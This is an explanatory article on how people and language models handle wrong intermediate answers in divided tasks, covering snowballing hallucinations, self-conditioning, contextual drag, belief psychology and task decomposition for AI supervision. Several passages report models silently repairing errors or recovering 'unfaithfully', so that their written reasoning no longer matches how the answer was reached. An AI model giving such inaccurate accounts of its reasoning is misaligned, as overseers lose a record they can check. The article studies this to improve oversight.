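# Do language models and people notice wrong intermediate answers, or reason on from them?

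## What can happen to a wrong intermediate answer

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller ones, giving these to separate workers and combining their results. A worker can be a person or a language model, which is a program that writes by predicting how a text continues. Offices and laboratories have long divided work this way, and developers now chain language models together to write software or answer questions. However the task is divided, most workers start from a result that someone else produced, and some of those results are wrong.

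Suppose a school wants to know whether 312 pupils can travel in 6 coaches. The teacher organising the trip asks one colleague how many seats each coach has and another whether any staff need seats. The first, who has the hire firm's list, says 53, and the second says the staff will go by car. The teacher multiplies 6 by 53, gets 318 and answers yes, with 6 seats to spare.

The questions form a small tree, with the school's question at the top and two subquestions below it. Either subquestion could branch again, for example if the colleague with the list had to ask somebody which firm the school uses. The reply to a subquestion is called a subanswer. The colleague who supplies "53" works upstream of the organiser, who works downstream.

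The research organisation Ought took this structure much further. Its *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom can also have a hundred assistants. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for thinking done through many small, mostly independent tasks. Hardly anyone in such an arrangement sees the whole problem.

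### The same structure inside one model

A language model can also split up a question on its own. Given the coach problem, it may write that a coach has 53 seats, that six coaches therefore have 318, and that 318 is more than 312, before answering yes. Step-by-step text before an answer is called a chain of thought. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to a school exercise in which pupils must show how they arrived at the answer.

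A model writes its text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it. By the time the model multiplies, "53 seats" is an input like any other, so the same model both produces the number and reasons from it. Unlike in the school's case, the original question and every earlier step are still visible in the model's context, which is the text available to it as it writes.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary chain of thought with two stricter forms. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes explicit subquestions and subanswers in a single context. In factored decomposition, it lists subquestions, answers each in a fresh context, and then uses the collected pairs to answer the original question. The context for a subquestion about how many seats a coach has would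 then not include the 312 pupils.

### Which errors a worker can see

Suppose the colleague misreads the list. If he swaps two digits and reports 35, six coaches have 210 seats and the answer becomes no. If he reads the line for a slightly smaller vehicle and reports 51, they have 306 seats and the answer is again no. Both errors do the same harm, but the organiser is much more likely to notice the first, because anyone who has booked coaches knows that a full-size one seats about fifty. Since 51 is plausible, the organiser can catch that error only by checking the number against something else, such as the firm's list or the paperwork from last year's trip.

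Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, use "re-derivability" to mean how far a worker can rebuild the information it needs from the original problem. They use a chain of four model workers that extract the facts, set up the sum, compute it and format the result. Each worker normally sees only its predecessor's message, so the experimenters vary re-derivability by showing the original problem again to none, one, two or three of the later workers. In the school's case, the multiplication is fully re-derivable because anyone can redo 6 × 53, but the number of seats is re-derivable only if the list is passed along too.

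Inside a chain of thought the same principle sorts errors by where they fall. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish these cases:

- A copying error garbles a number that stands correctly earlier in the text. If the chain has already given 53 and then goes on with 35, the remedy is a few lines up.
- A calculation error spoils a number at its first appearance, as in 6 × 53 = 308. No earlier line contains the right value, so the model has to redo the sum.
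- A propagated calculation error appears at least twice. The repeated 308 looks like confirmation, though both figures come from one slip.

Some wrong subanswers still lead to the right conclusion. If the colleague had reported 55, the total would have been 330 and the answer still yes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives another example, in which a model had to say whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model chose "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude was the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was correct. Researchers who insert a mistake on purpose (a planted error) have to exclude such cases, so Yee and colleagues checked by hand that each planted number would make the final answer wrong if the model carried on from it.

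### Five outcomes, and the opposite mistake

Suppose the organiser receives 35. The simplest outcome is that she follows the wrong answer, so she multiplies it, gets 210 and answers no. *Faith and Fate* (2023) would call her result a propagation error, which is a correct computation on a wrong input, and the colleague's misreading a local error.

She may instead think that 35 cannot be right, replace it with 53 and answer yes without mentioning the change, which is silent repair. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses the term "restoration error" for the same behaviour in a single model, which makes a mistake in one step and corrects it later without acknowledging it.

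Flagging means saying that the input is wrong or does not fit. The organiser might write that 35 seems too low and that the firm's list gives 53. If she has no better figure, she might decline to answer until somebody checks. Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the model names the error. Otherwise they call it unfaithful, because the written steps no longer support the conclusion.

A worker can also ignore the input. For example, the organiser never reads the colleague's note and answers yes because the same six coaches took a year group of this size last summer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the term "ignored reasoning" for cases where a model disregards its own written steps.

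The remaining outcome is to notice the wrong answer and follow it anyway. The organiser has the list in front of her, notes that it gives 53 seats, and still multiplies by 35. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model citing the correct evidence and then adopting the wrong answer in another model's message. This outcome should be treated separately because it needs a different remedy, since more evidence will not help a person or model that already has the evidence and does not act on it.

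Rejecting an input does not guarantee a good result either. The organiser may reject the colleague's figure of 35, guess 50 instead, calculate 300 seats and still answer "no". In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) distinguish this from using the number given. The coach example shows why they need to look at more than the yes-or-no answer. The organiser answers "no" in both cases, but gets 210 seats from the colleague's number and 300 from their own guess.

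The opposite mistake is a false alarm, which means rejecting a correct subanswer or reporting it as wrong. In the coach example, this happens if the colleague correctly says 53 but the organiser remembers an older type of coach with 49 seats and rejects the figure. Six times 49 is 294, so she answers no and the school pays for a coach it does not need. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out two related terms from research on people who take advice from AI. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

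### Turning the outcomes into rates

Four fractions cover most of what experimenters count.

| Measure | Cases counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Following rate | the worker reaches the wrong conclusion that the subanswer implies | all wrong subanswers received |
| Override rate | the worker is right alone but wrong after reading the message | all questions the worker gets right alone |
| Flagging rate | the worker openly reports the error | all wrong subanswers received |
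| False-alarm rate | the worker rejects or reports the subanswer | all correct subanswers received |

Suppose the organiser handles 100 trips, with a wrong subanswer in 40 and a correct one in 60. She follows 22 of the wrong subanswers, flags 10, and gets the other 8 trips right without comment. Her following rate is 22/40, or 55%, and her flagging rate is 10/40, or 25%. If she also objects to 6 of the correct subanswers, her false-alarm rate is 6/60, or 10%. The flagging rate needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate, because a worker who objected to every subanswer would have a flagging rate of 100%.

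To calculate the override rate, we also need to know how she does without help. Suppose she would have got 75 of the 100 right alone, but gets 12 of those wrong after reading her colleagues' notes. The override rate is then 12/75, or 16%. The other 10 cases in which she followed a wrong note don't count towards it, because she would have got them wrong anyway.

The override rate depends on the denominator. Gong and colleagues divide by every question that the model answers correctly alone in at least two of three attempts, whether or not the message it then receives is wrong. By that method, the organiser's rate is 12/75, or 16%. If 30 of the 75 came with a wrong note and all 12 overrides fall among them, the rate for wrong notes alone is 12/30, or 40%. Both figures are correct, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which denominator each one uses.

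Studies of people usually ask participants for a decision twice, to learn what they would have done alone. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), participants decide, see the advice, then decide again. A participant who is right at first and then sees wrong advice over-relies on it by switching, and shows correct self-reliance by keeping the first decision. The study excludes cases where the first decision already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also uses separate fractions for correct and wrong advice. Simple agreement would mix the two, so a person who accepts everything from a mostly accurate adviser would seem to be judging the advice carefully.

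### Why the final answer is not enough

Someone who sees only how often the organiser is right can separate some of the outcomes, but not all of them.

| What the organiser does with "35" | Final answer | Mentions a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | no | no |
| Repairs it silently | yes | no |
| Flags it and uses 53 | yes | yes |
| Ignores it | yes | no |
| Notices but follows | no | perhaps, in her notes |

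Silent repair and ignoring give identical rows, but they are very different habits and can lead to different answers when the facts change. Suppose the firm sends smaller coaches this year and the colleague correctly reports 45 seats. Six of them hold 270 people, so the answer is now no. An organiser who reads the notes and corrects implausible figures will accept 45, which is plausible, and answer correctly. One who relies on last summer's trip will say yes, leaving 42 pupils without seats.

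Experimenters can test whether a worker uses earlier reasoning or solves the problem afresh by changing what the worker sees. Bu and colleagues replace the upstream message with a fixed line that contains no information. If the worker does equally well with that line, there is no sign that it was using the message. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning. They then hide the question, so that the model has only the corrupted steps to go on, to test whether a right answer comes from those steps or from solving the problem afresh. They also use unpublished problems they wrote themselves, in case the model remembers the answers to well-known ones.

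A common measure for chains of thought has the same ambiguity. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaces one step with a mistaken version, lets the model continue from there, and counts how often its final answer changes. The share of answers that change is the corruption sensitivity. A low value may mean that the model ignores its written steps, or that it reads them closely and corrects the mistake. A high value does not quite prove that the model reasoned from the mistake either, since Nilayam and colleagues warn that a revised answer may reflect chance, formatting or a fresh calculation rather than a judgment about the input.

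### What depends on it for the supervision of AI

Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from people who want to supervise AI systems on tasks too large for anyone to judge whole. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of economic policy and the security of a large computer network. In the paper's scheme, a person breaks a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the subanswers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The model answers at random at first, so wrong subanswers are normal. If the person relies on a wrong subanswer, the error can end up in the model's training data.

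How far errors spread in such a tree depends on whether workers reason on from wrong answers, repair them or flag them. EleutherAI, a research group that tried the approach on arithmetic, says a major problem is that every step must be right for the final answer to be valid. That is true if every worker reasons on from the answers they receive. With 100 steps, each right 99 times in 100 and independent of the others, all of them are right only about 37% of the time. The results could be much better if workers repair or flag errors, but worse if they raise false alarms.

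Supervisors also need a usable record of the reasoning. Ought argues for dividing work because people can then supervise the steps as well as the result, and a later Ought project also divided up the judging of arguments. Silent repair corrects the answer but leaves the error in the record. "35 seats" stays in the file, and the next worker, who needs a price per seat, divides by it. If the organiser ignored the note, an overseer can approve every line of the record without checking the reasoning that led to the answer. Following the note leaves a record that matches the reasoning, but the final answer is wrong. Flagging the error allows both a correct answer and a usable record, but somebody has to find the time to write the objection and somebody else has to deal with it. In most of Ought's early trials with human participants, each person had about 90 seconds per subquestion.

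## The view that workers build on whatever they are given

On the pessimistic view, workers treat whatever they receive as settled. They rarely repair a wrong subanswer or object to it, so it normally leads to the wrong conclusion it implies. The best evidence for this view comes from cases where the worker could have spotted the error. Models have asserted things that they reject when asked about them separately, and people have remembered a statement as true although they had just read on a screen that it was false.

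### How an error becomes evidence

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The model can write "that was wrong" and start again, but the wrong line stays in its context because this loop never deletes tokens.

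The probabilities come from training, most of which uses text written by people. Each adjustment makes the token that actually came next a little more probable. People mostly write sentences that agree with the ones before, so after "No, they won't all fit, because six coaches have only", a human author gives a number below 312. A model that has learned this pattern will do the same after its own "No", even if the "No" is mistaken and the number of seats must be wrong to match it.

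Wrong answers can also make later errors more likely when the later steps don't use those answers. A worksheet with several wrong sums on it is probably the work of a careless pupil, so the next sum on it is more likely to be wrong than a sum in a textbook. A good predictor of text should reproduce that difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar explanation and connects it with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Users rely on that ability when the earlier text is right.

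### Snowballing in ChatGPT and GPT-4

The first well-known demonstration is now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for questions that would tempt a model to answer before working anything out, and that no model could answer correctly in the single step of producing one token. They built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

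- Is this number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so a model that said no had to invent factors.
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The answer was always no, so a mistaken yes called for a name.
- Given twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, can a traveller get from this city to that one? The answer was again always no, and a mistaken yes needed a flight that was not on the list.

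GPT-4's first token was yes or no 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT's was 98.40% of the time. ChatGPT got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%. Every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. The researchers then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

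Ignorance cannot explain most of these errors, since the model could reject the claim when the "No" or "Yes" was not shown. But the two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers asked only about false claims and did not measure how often the model rejects true ones.

The questions also made a hasty answer likely. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. Snowballing still occurred in the remaining errors, and about 95% of GPT-4's wrong answers contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. ChatGPT once counted three flights out of a city when there were two, then made up the third.

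Current models usually reason before they answer, so hasty yes-or-no answers matter less than they did. Mistakes partway through the reasoning are a more lasting problem. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes reasoning models that misstate facts they know because of something earlier in their own reasoning, and reports that this is very common among their factual errors. *FoE* (2026), short for "forest of errors", traces how a model reuses a wrong value or assumption, which produces further errors. Correcting a later error does little good while the original one remains in the text.

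### New errors from old ones

An error that a model only carries forward does limited damage. If a running total is 3 too high and every later addition is correct, the total stays 3 too high. But Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the earlier text also make new errors more likely.

Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the experimenters name one or more words, and the model looks up the numbers, adds them to a running total and reports it. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total becomes −39.

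In the main experiment, each turn had one word, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Some of the decline comes from small risks adding up, as in the chain of 100 steps mentioned earlier. If each step is right with probability *p*, the chance of a run without mistakes falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. A worker who is right 99 times in 100 therefore has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. But the formula assumes that *p* stays the same, and the models' accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as right if the model updates its last total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the fall consists of new mistakes.

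During a run, the text gets longer and also accumulates errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, accuracy rose with model size. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), were nearly perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even for these three models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Greater model size had therefore largely solved the problem of long text, but not the problem of earlier errors.

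Asking the models to check their work did not solve the problem either. One variant of the prompt included an instruction to recheck the last total, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before dealing with the next word. Google's Gemma3 models, which wrote out their steps for this test, did better at first, but the checking used up their context and their performance collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes when recalculating. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped more, as we would expect if the old errors were causing the problem, but this only works when the worker does not need the deleted text.

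The researchers also read annotated failures of AI agents on three tests more realistic than adding up numbers. They judged that something like self-conditioning was at work in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They based these estimates on reading alone and did not manipulate the agents' histories to test them.

### Whether thinking removes the effect

The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from the same experiments. A thinking model is trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before each answer, and the training rewards correct answers whether or not they fit the preceding text. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Ordinary chain of thought did not have this effect in Gemma3.

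This does not mean that the thinking models noticed the errors. The researchers found that the models' written reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers, which is closer to ignoring an input than to repairing it. Ignoring the earlier answers was a good strategy here, because the dictionary and all the words were still in the context. But a worker who receives only "53 seats", without the hire firm's list, cannot start again.

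Wrong material that bears directly on the question is harder to ignore. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two complete but wrong solutions to a problem, and told them to verify each solution before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a single wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41%, although thinking models from the same family had not shown this effect in the adding task. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 52% to 17.5%.

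The scores of the strongest models in the test fell much less. On thirteen hard problems from the 2025 competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. Each model also had a set of problems on which one wrong draft did not lower its score. With so few problems, these drops could be partly due to chance, so the evidence shows at most a small effect for the best models.

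Cheng and colleagues tested whether the other models did worse because they failed to detect the error. They stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong, but accuracy on most tasks still dropped substantially. They also used a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, because its solutions can be drawn as trees and compared. After seeing a wrong draft, the models produced solutions that were closer in structure to the draft than the ones they produced without seeing it. Some models recovered when they had themselves judged the draft incorrect, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

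Training can weaken the tendency to build on wrong drafts. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. This raised its score on the 2024 problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, but it also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in a conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and asked the question again. Performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was allowed only a little thinking. In smaller models, five repetitions of the mistake lowered performance by at least 14 points more than one did.

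### Whether larger models snowball faster

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) seems to contradict the hope that this problem will go away as models improve. Models of different sizes wrote long factual answers, and a checker built on Anthropic's Claude compared each claim with the web. The paper measured how much more often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim than it follows a supported one. For Qwen3 models, this ratio rose from 1.08 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 at 8 billion.

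The ratio rose even though errors became rarer. As the models grew, the chance that a supported claim was followed by an unsupported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these figures by the ratios shows that the chance of an unsupported claim following another unsupported one fell from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model makes fewer errors in both situations, but a first error raises its error rate more. The same holds over a whole answer. On one set of prompts, the error rate of the 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from about 63% at the start to 72% at the end, while that of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 11% to 28%.

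Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so a gap in knowledge could produce two errors in a row without the first causing the second. Chakrabarti checks for this by separately examining answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, and the pattern remains. In an intervention, a stronger model ran alongside the weaker one, and where their predictions diverged sharply, the procedure made tokens with an unusual degree of disagreement less likely. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. The weaker models evidently had better continuations available, but because the procedure uses a stronger model's predictions, it cannot show how much harm the first error did by itself.

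The results are more consistent than the titles suggest. Sinha and colleagues also found that larger models get further overall and remain susceptible to errors in their history. Thinking models were their exception, but Chakrabarti ran every model with thinking off and left reasoning chains out of the study. Neither study shows whether a first error throws a larger thinking model further off course.

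Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty about the next token, which might be used to catch such errors, jumps at the first unsupported claim but is halfway back to normal within a single token. A standard detector, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly, gave a signal about 30% weaker on the unsupported claims that followed than on the first.

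### Believing a statement in order to understand it

Descartes held that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza held that people accept a statement as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, pointed out that the two accounts predict different results only if something interrupts a person before they finish assessing the statement. On Spinoza's account, an interruption should leave people believing false statements but should not make them doubt true ones.

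To test this, the psychologists told 35 students that they would learn words of the Hopi language. A screen showed sentences with invented nouns, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and then, after most of them, showed the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button at once. Later the students said which sentences had been true. A second experiment used smiling men, and the screen described their happiness as real or faked.

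| Correct answers | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |
| Real smiles | 60% | 65% |
| Faked smiles | 65% | 35% |

In the experiment with smiles, every participant saw the word "true" or "false" before some faces and after others, and the order made no difference. A third experiment used no interruption. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then either judged sentences about it or only speed-read them. Speed-reading a false sentence reduced the rate at which students correctly rejected it ten seconds later from 83% to 76%. Students who had judged the sentence the first time did better the second time, so repetition alone does not explain the drop.

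When work is divided, it matters whether people also reason from what they have failed to reject. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave participants false information about a criminal defendant and then asked them to sentence him. The false details influenced the sentences of participants who were distracted by a second task. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, take this as evidence that people use information they accepted while distracted as a premise in later inferences, which the pessimistic view requires.

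### What the later experiments changed

The evidence from 1990 is weak in places. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, and the increase in false sentences remembered as true, from 21% to 33%, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A more serious objection is that participants knew nothing about twyrins or glarks, so they could learn which sentences were false only from the screen.

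Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, tested assertions about which people had relevant beliefs. Participants rejected false assertions efficiently, even while doing a second task. In another experiment, false assertions slowed or disrupted affirmative responses in a task that did not involve meaning, which suggests that people register falsehood without trying to. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, participants mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false. When the statements were implausible, they more often mistook true ones for false.

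Another objection comes from *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019), which found that distraction damages people's memory for the word "true" as well as for "false". If the mind marked only falsehoods, distraction should damage only memory for "false". The Psychonomic Society's commentary on the paper, *How do we decide what’s true or false?*, suggests that people remember whichever label is useful. Someone learning a language gains little from hearing that a translation is wrong, but in a quiz it helps to know both the right and the wrong answers.

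Spinoza's account still has defenders. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that we form beliefs before applying our background knowledge, so we at first believe even what we know to be false. Porot and Mandelbaum add a separate capacity for rejection, which tests plausibility and sources but needs attention and often goes unused. They use it to answer theories of epistemic vigilance, which hold that people evolved to screen what others tell them. These defenders disagree with Richter about what happens in the first moment after reading and how much effort rejection takes. The disagreement makes little difference to the school trip. On both accounts, an organiser with time to spare can reject 35 seats but has no way to reject 51 without the list.

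## The view that capable workers catch bad inputs

On the optimistic view, an organiser who rejects 35 seats is typical. People and models compare what they receive with what they already know, and the better they know the task, the fewer wrong intermediate answers they miss. The view predicts only that workers repair or flag most of the errors they have the means to detect. This excludes errors like 51 seats, which nobody could catch without the list.

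### Why listeners check what they hear

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that human communication could not have lasted if listeners believed everything. People speak to influence others, and a false statement sometimes does that better than a true one. If listeners lost more from falsehoods than they gained from truths, they would do better to stop listening, and then speakers would have no reason to talk. Since people talk constantly, listeners must be able to sort good information from bad well enough to benefit overall. Sperber and colleagues call the mental mechanisms that do this sorting "epistemic vigilance".

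People use some of these mechanisms to judge whether a speaker is competent and means well. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate in the past, and four-year-olds can predict that an incompetent informant will be less reliable.

Others assess the content. Nobody can compare each new statement with everything they know, but understanding a sentence brings some related knowledge to mind, which may reveal a contradiction. The organiser can hardly work out what "35 seats" means for the trip without thinking about coaches, and then she remembers that they seat about fifty. If she thinks her colleague is careless, she rejects his number. If she trusts him and is unsure about coaches, she changes her own belief. She has to stop and decide which belief to give up only if she trusts him and is also confident about coaches. Most checking therefore takes little effort and goes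 unnoticed.

### The reply to Gilbert

Gilbert's experiments seemed to show that people accept statements automatically and reject them only with effort. Sperber and colleagues answer that his students had no reason to care whether the statements were true. Nothing follows if "A twyrin is a doctor" is false, whereas someone who learns that "Patrick is a good father" is false finds out a good deal about Patrick. They cite experiments from 2005 in which Hasson, Simmons and Todorov followed a similar procedure with statements that are informative even when false, and found no automatic acceptance.

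Sperber and colleagues also see a gap in Gilbert's theory. Gilbert allows that people become critical when the circumstances call for it, but they argue that a person who was not already vigilant could not recognise those circumstances. They suggest that people understand and assess a sentence at the same time. A listener interprets it as if she were going to accept it, without yet accepting it.

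Hugo Mercier, another of the theory's authors, goes further in *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, an article in the magazine Reason. He accepts that people may take in a claim about an invented word, but says that their first reaction to "soft soap is edible" is to reject it. He compares human communication to the diet of an omnivore, which tries almost any food but quickly learns what to avoid. If openness and vigilance evolved together in this way, tired or distracted people should become more stubborn, because they fall back on an older, more conservative way of responding, and their common mistake should be to reject true claims. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) likewise describes mechanisms that lead people to reject messages that clash with their beliefs.

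Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In *Evaluating Information and Misinformation during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 1,791 people in six countries judged true and false statements from the media. The researchers varied the supposed source, which might be a doctor, a political leader or social media, and concluded that people were vigilant overall.

### Liars and honest mistakes

The evolutionary argument is mainly about deception, which limits how far it applies to divided work. Sperber and colleagues point out that other people are mistaken no more often than we are and know things that we don't, so we could benefit from trusting their competence blindly. Whether checking for incompetence is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes and how well it works. The colleague who misreads the hire firm's list wants the trip to succeed as much as the organiser does. The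 organiser's ability to catch his mistake therefore has to come from checking the content, which works equally well on lies and mistakes.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian disputes the theory even for deception. His paper *The Evolution of Testimony* distinguishes bare vigilance (being on the lookout for deception) from effective vigilance (often detecting it). Research on lie detection finds only a few weak cues to lying, so he concludes that communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest. Sperber replied, in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), that listeners' vigilance largely explains this honesty. Fear of exposure may also make people more careful, but it cannot prevent every misreading. Michaelian leaves open how much vigilance about competence contributes, though he suspects it contributes little because most people are competent most of the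 time.

### Why extra information should not hurt

A more general argument comes from decision theory. A reasoner who is free to ignore a message cannot expect to do worse by reading it, a result often called Good's theorem after the statistician I. J. Good.

Let *s* be the true state of the world, *a* an action, *u*(*a*, *s*) the value of the result, and *m* a message. Without the message, the best the reasoner can expect is

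V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

If she reads the message and then chooses, she can expect

V₁ = Σₘ P(*m*) maxₐ Σₛ P(*s* | *m*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

V₁ is at least as large as V₀. Whichever message she receives, she can still take the action that was best without it, and that action is worth V₀ on average over all messages. She switches only when a message makes another action better.

Suppose the organiser plans 1,000 trips, and the coaches she has in mind are big enough for 750 of them. If she knows nothing else, she should always answer yes, and she will be right 750 times. Suppose a colleague then tells her each time whether the coaches are big enough, and he is right 90% of the time both when they are and when they aren't. He says no 300 times and is right in 225 of them, so she should follow him, and she will be right 900 times. If he is right only 60% of the time, he says no 450 times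 and is right in just 150 of them, so she should ignore him and always answer yes, which is still right 750 times.

The argument depends on her knowing how reliable he is. If she believes he is right 90% of the time when the truth is 60%, she follows every note and is right 600 times, 150 fewer than if she had never read them. The theorem calculates averages from the reasoner's own probabilities, so it protects her in practice only if those probabilities match the facts. She must also be able to disregard a message after reading it. Cheng and colleagues labelled drafts as wrong and found that some models could not reliably disregard them.

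The theorem does not imply that a good reasoner notices errors. When her colleague is right 90% of the time, the organiser does best by following all his notes, including the 100 wrong ones. She would have been right alone in 75 of those cases, so her override rate is 75/750, or 10%, even though she gets 150 more trips right overall. An override rate alone therefore cannot show that a worker would be better off without the messages. Experiments that plant an error in every message have a related problem, because a worker who has learned to expect mostly correct messages may have good reason to follow the wrong ones.

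### How often models recovered from planted errors

Yee and colleagues tested whether models correct errors when they have the information to do so. They used GPT-4 (March 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Llama-3 70B, all far behind the models of late 2026. Each model first solved arithmetic word problems step by step from four standard collections. The researchers discarded solutions with faulty reasoning or a wrong answer, sampled 300 of the rest for each model and collection, and changed a number in each, usually by 1, 2 or 3. They then deleted the text after the error and had the model continue. The model could still see the original question, so it could always work out the right value.

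In the first experiment, the researchers added either 1 or 101 to the number. The models still reached the right answer in 32% to 79% of cases with the small error, depending on the model and the collection, and in 79% to 100% with the large one. Like the organiser, the models were better at rejecting a number that was obviously wrong.

Annotators then read the responses to see how each model had recovered. A recovery counted as "faithful" if the response commented on the error, redid the calculation without comment, or simply wrote the right number after the wrong one. The last two don't mention the error, but a reader can still see the correction. A recovery counted as "unfaithful" if the right value turned up later and nothing intelligible in the text explained where it came from. The table lists faithful recoveries as visible and unfaithful ones as hidden, and gives the results for GSM8K,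 a collection of multi-step school problems.

| Model | Added to the number | Visible recovery | Hidden recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1 | 3% | 29% | 68% |
| Llama-3 70B | 101 | 7% | 72% | 21% |

Yee and colleagues conclude that factors that make one kind of recovery more common make the other rarer, and that there must be two separate mechanisms. The table supports this only in part. Larger errors shifted GPT-4 from hidden to visible recovery and Claude from visible to hidden, but increased both kinds in Llama. Part of the fall in hidden recoveries in GPT-4 also follows from the three outcomes adding up to 100%. Once 81% of all responses were visible recoveries, at most 19% could be hidden ones. Another explanation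 would be that a single mechanism detects large errors more often, and a model's writing habits determine whether the correction appears in its response.

In the second experiment, the researchers added a sign that the earlier text might contain mistakes by replacing ten of its characters at random, leaving the numbers alone. Claude's recovery rate rose from between 62% and 70% to at least 98% in every collection, and nearly all these recoveries were hidden. The typing errors may have made the model more likely to treat the text as unreliable, as Yee and colleagues suppose. Or the model may have stopped relying on the damaged text and solved the problem again from the question, which would not require detecting the wrong number.

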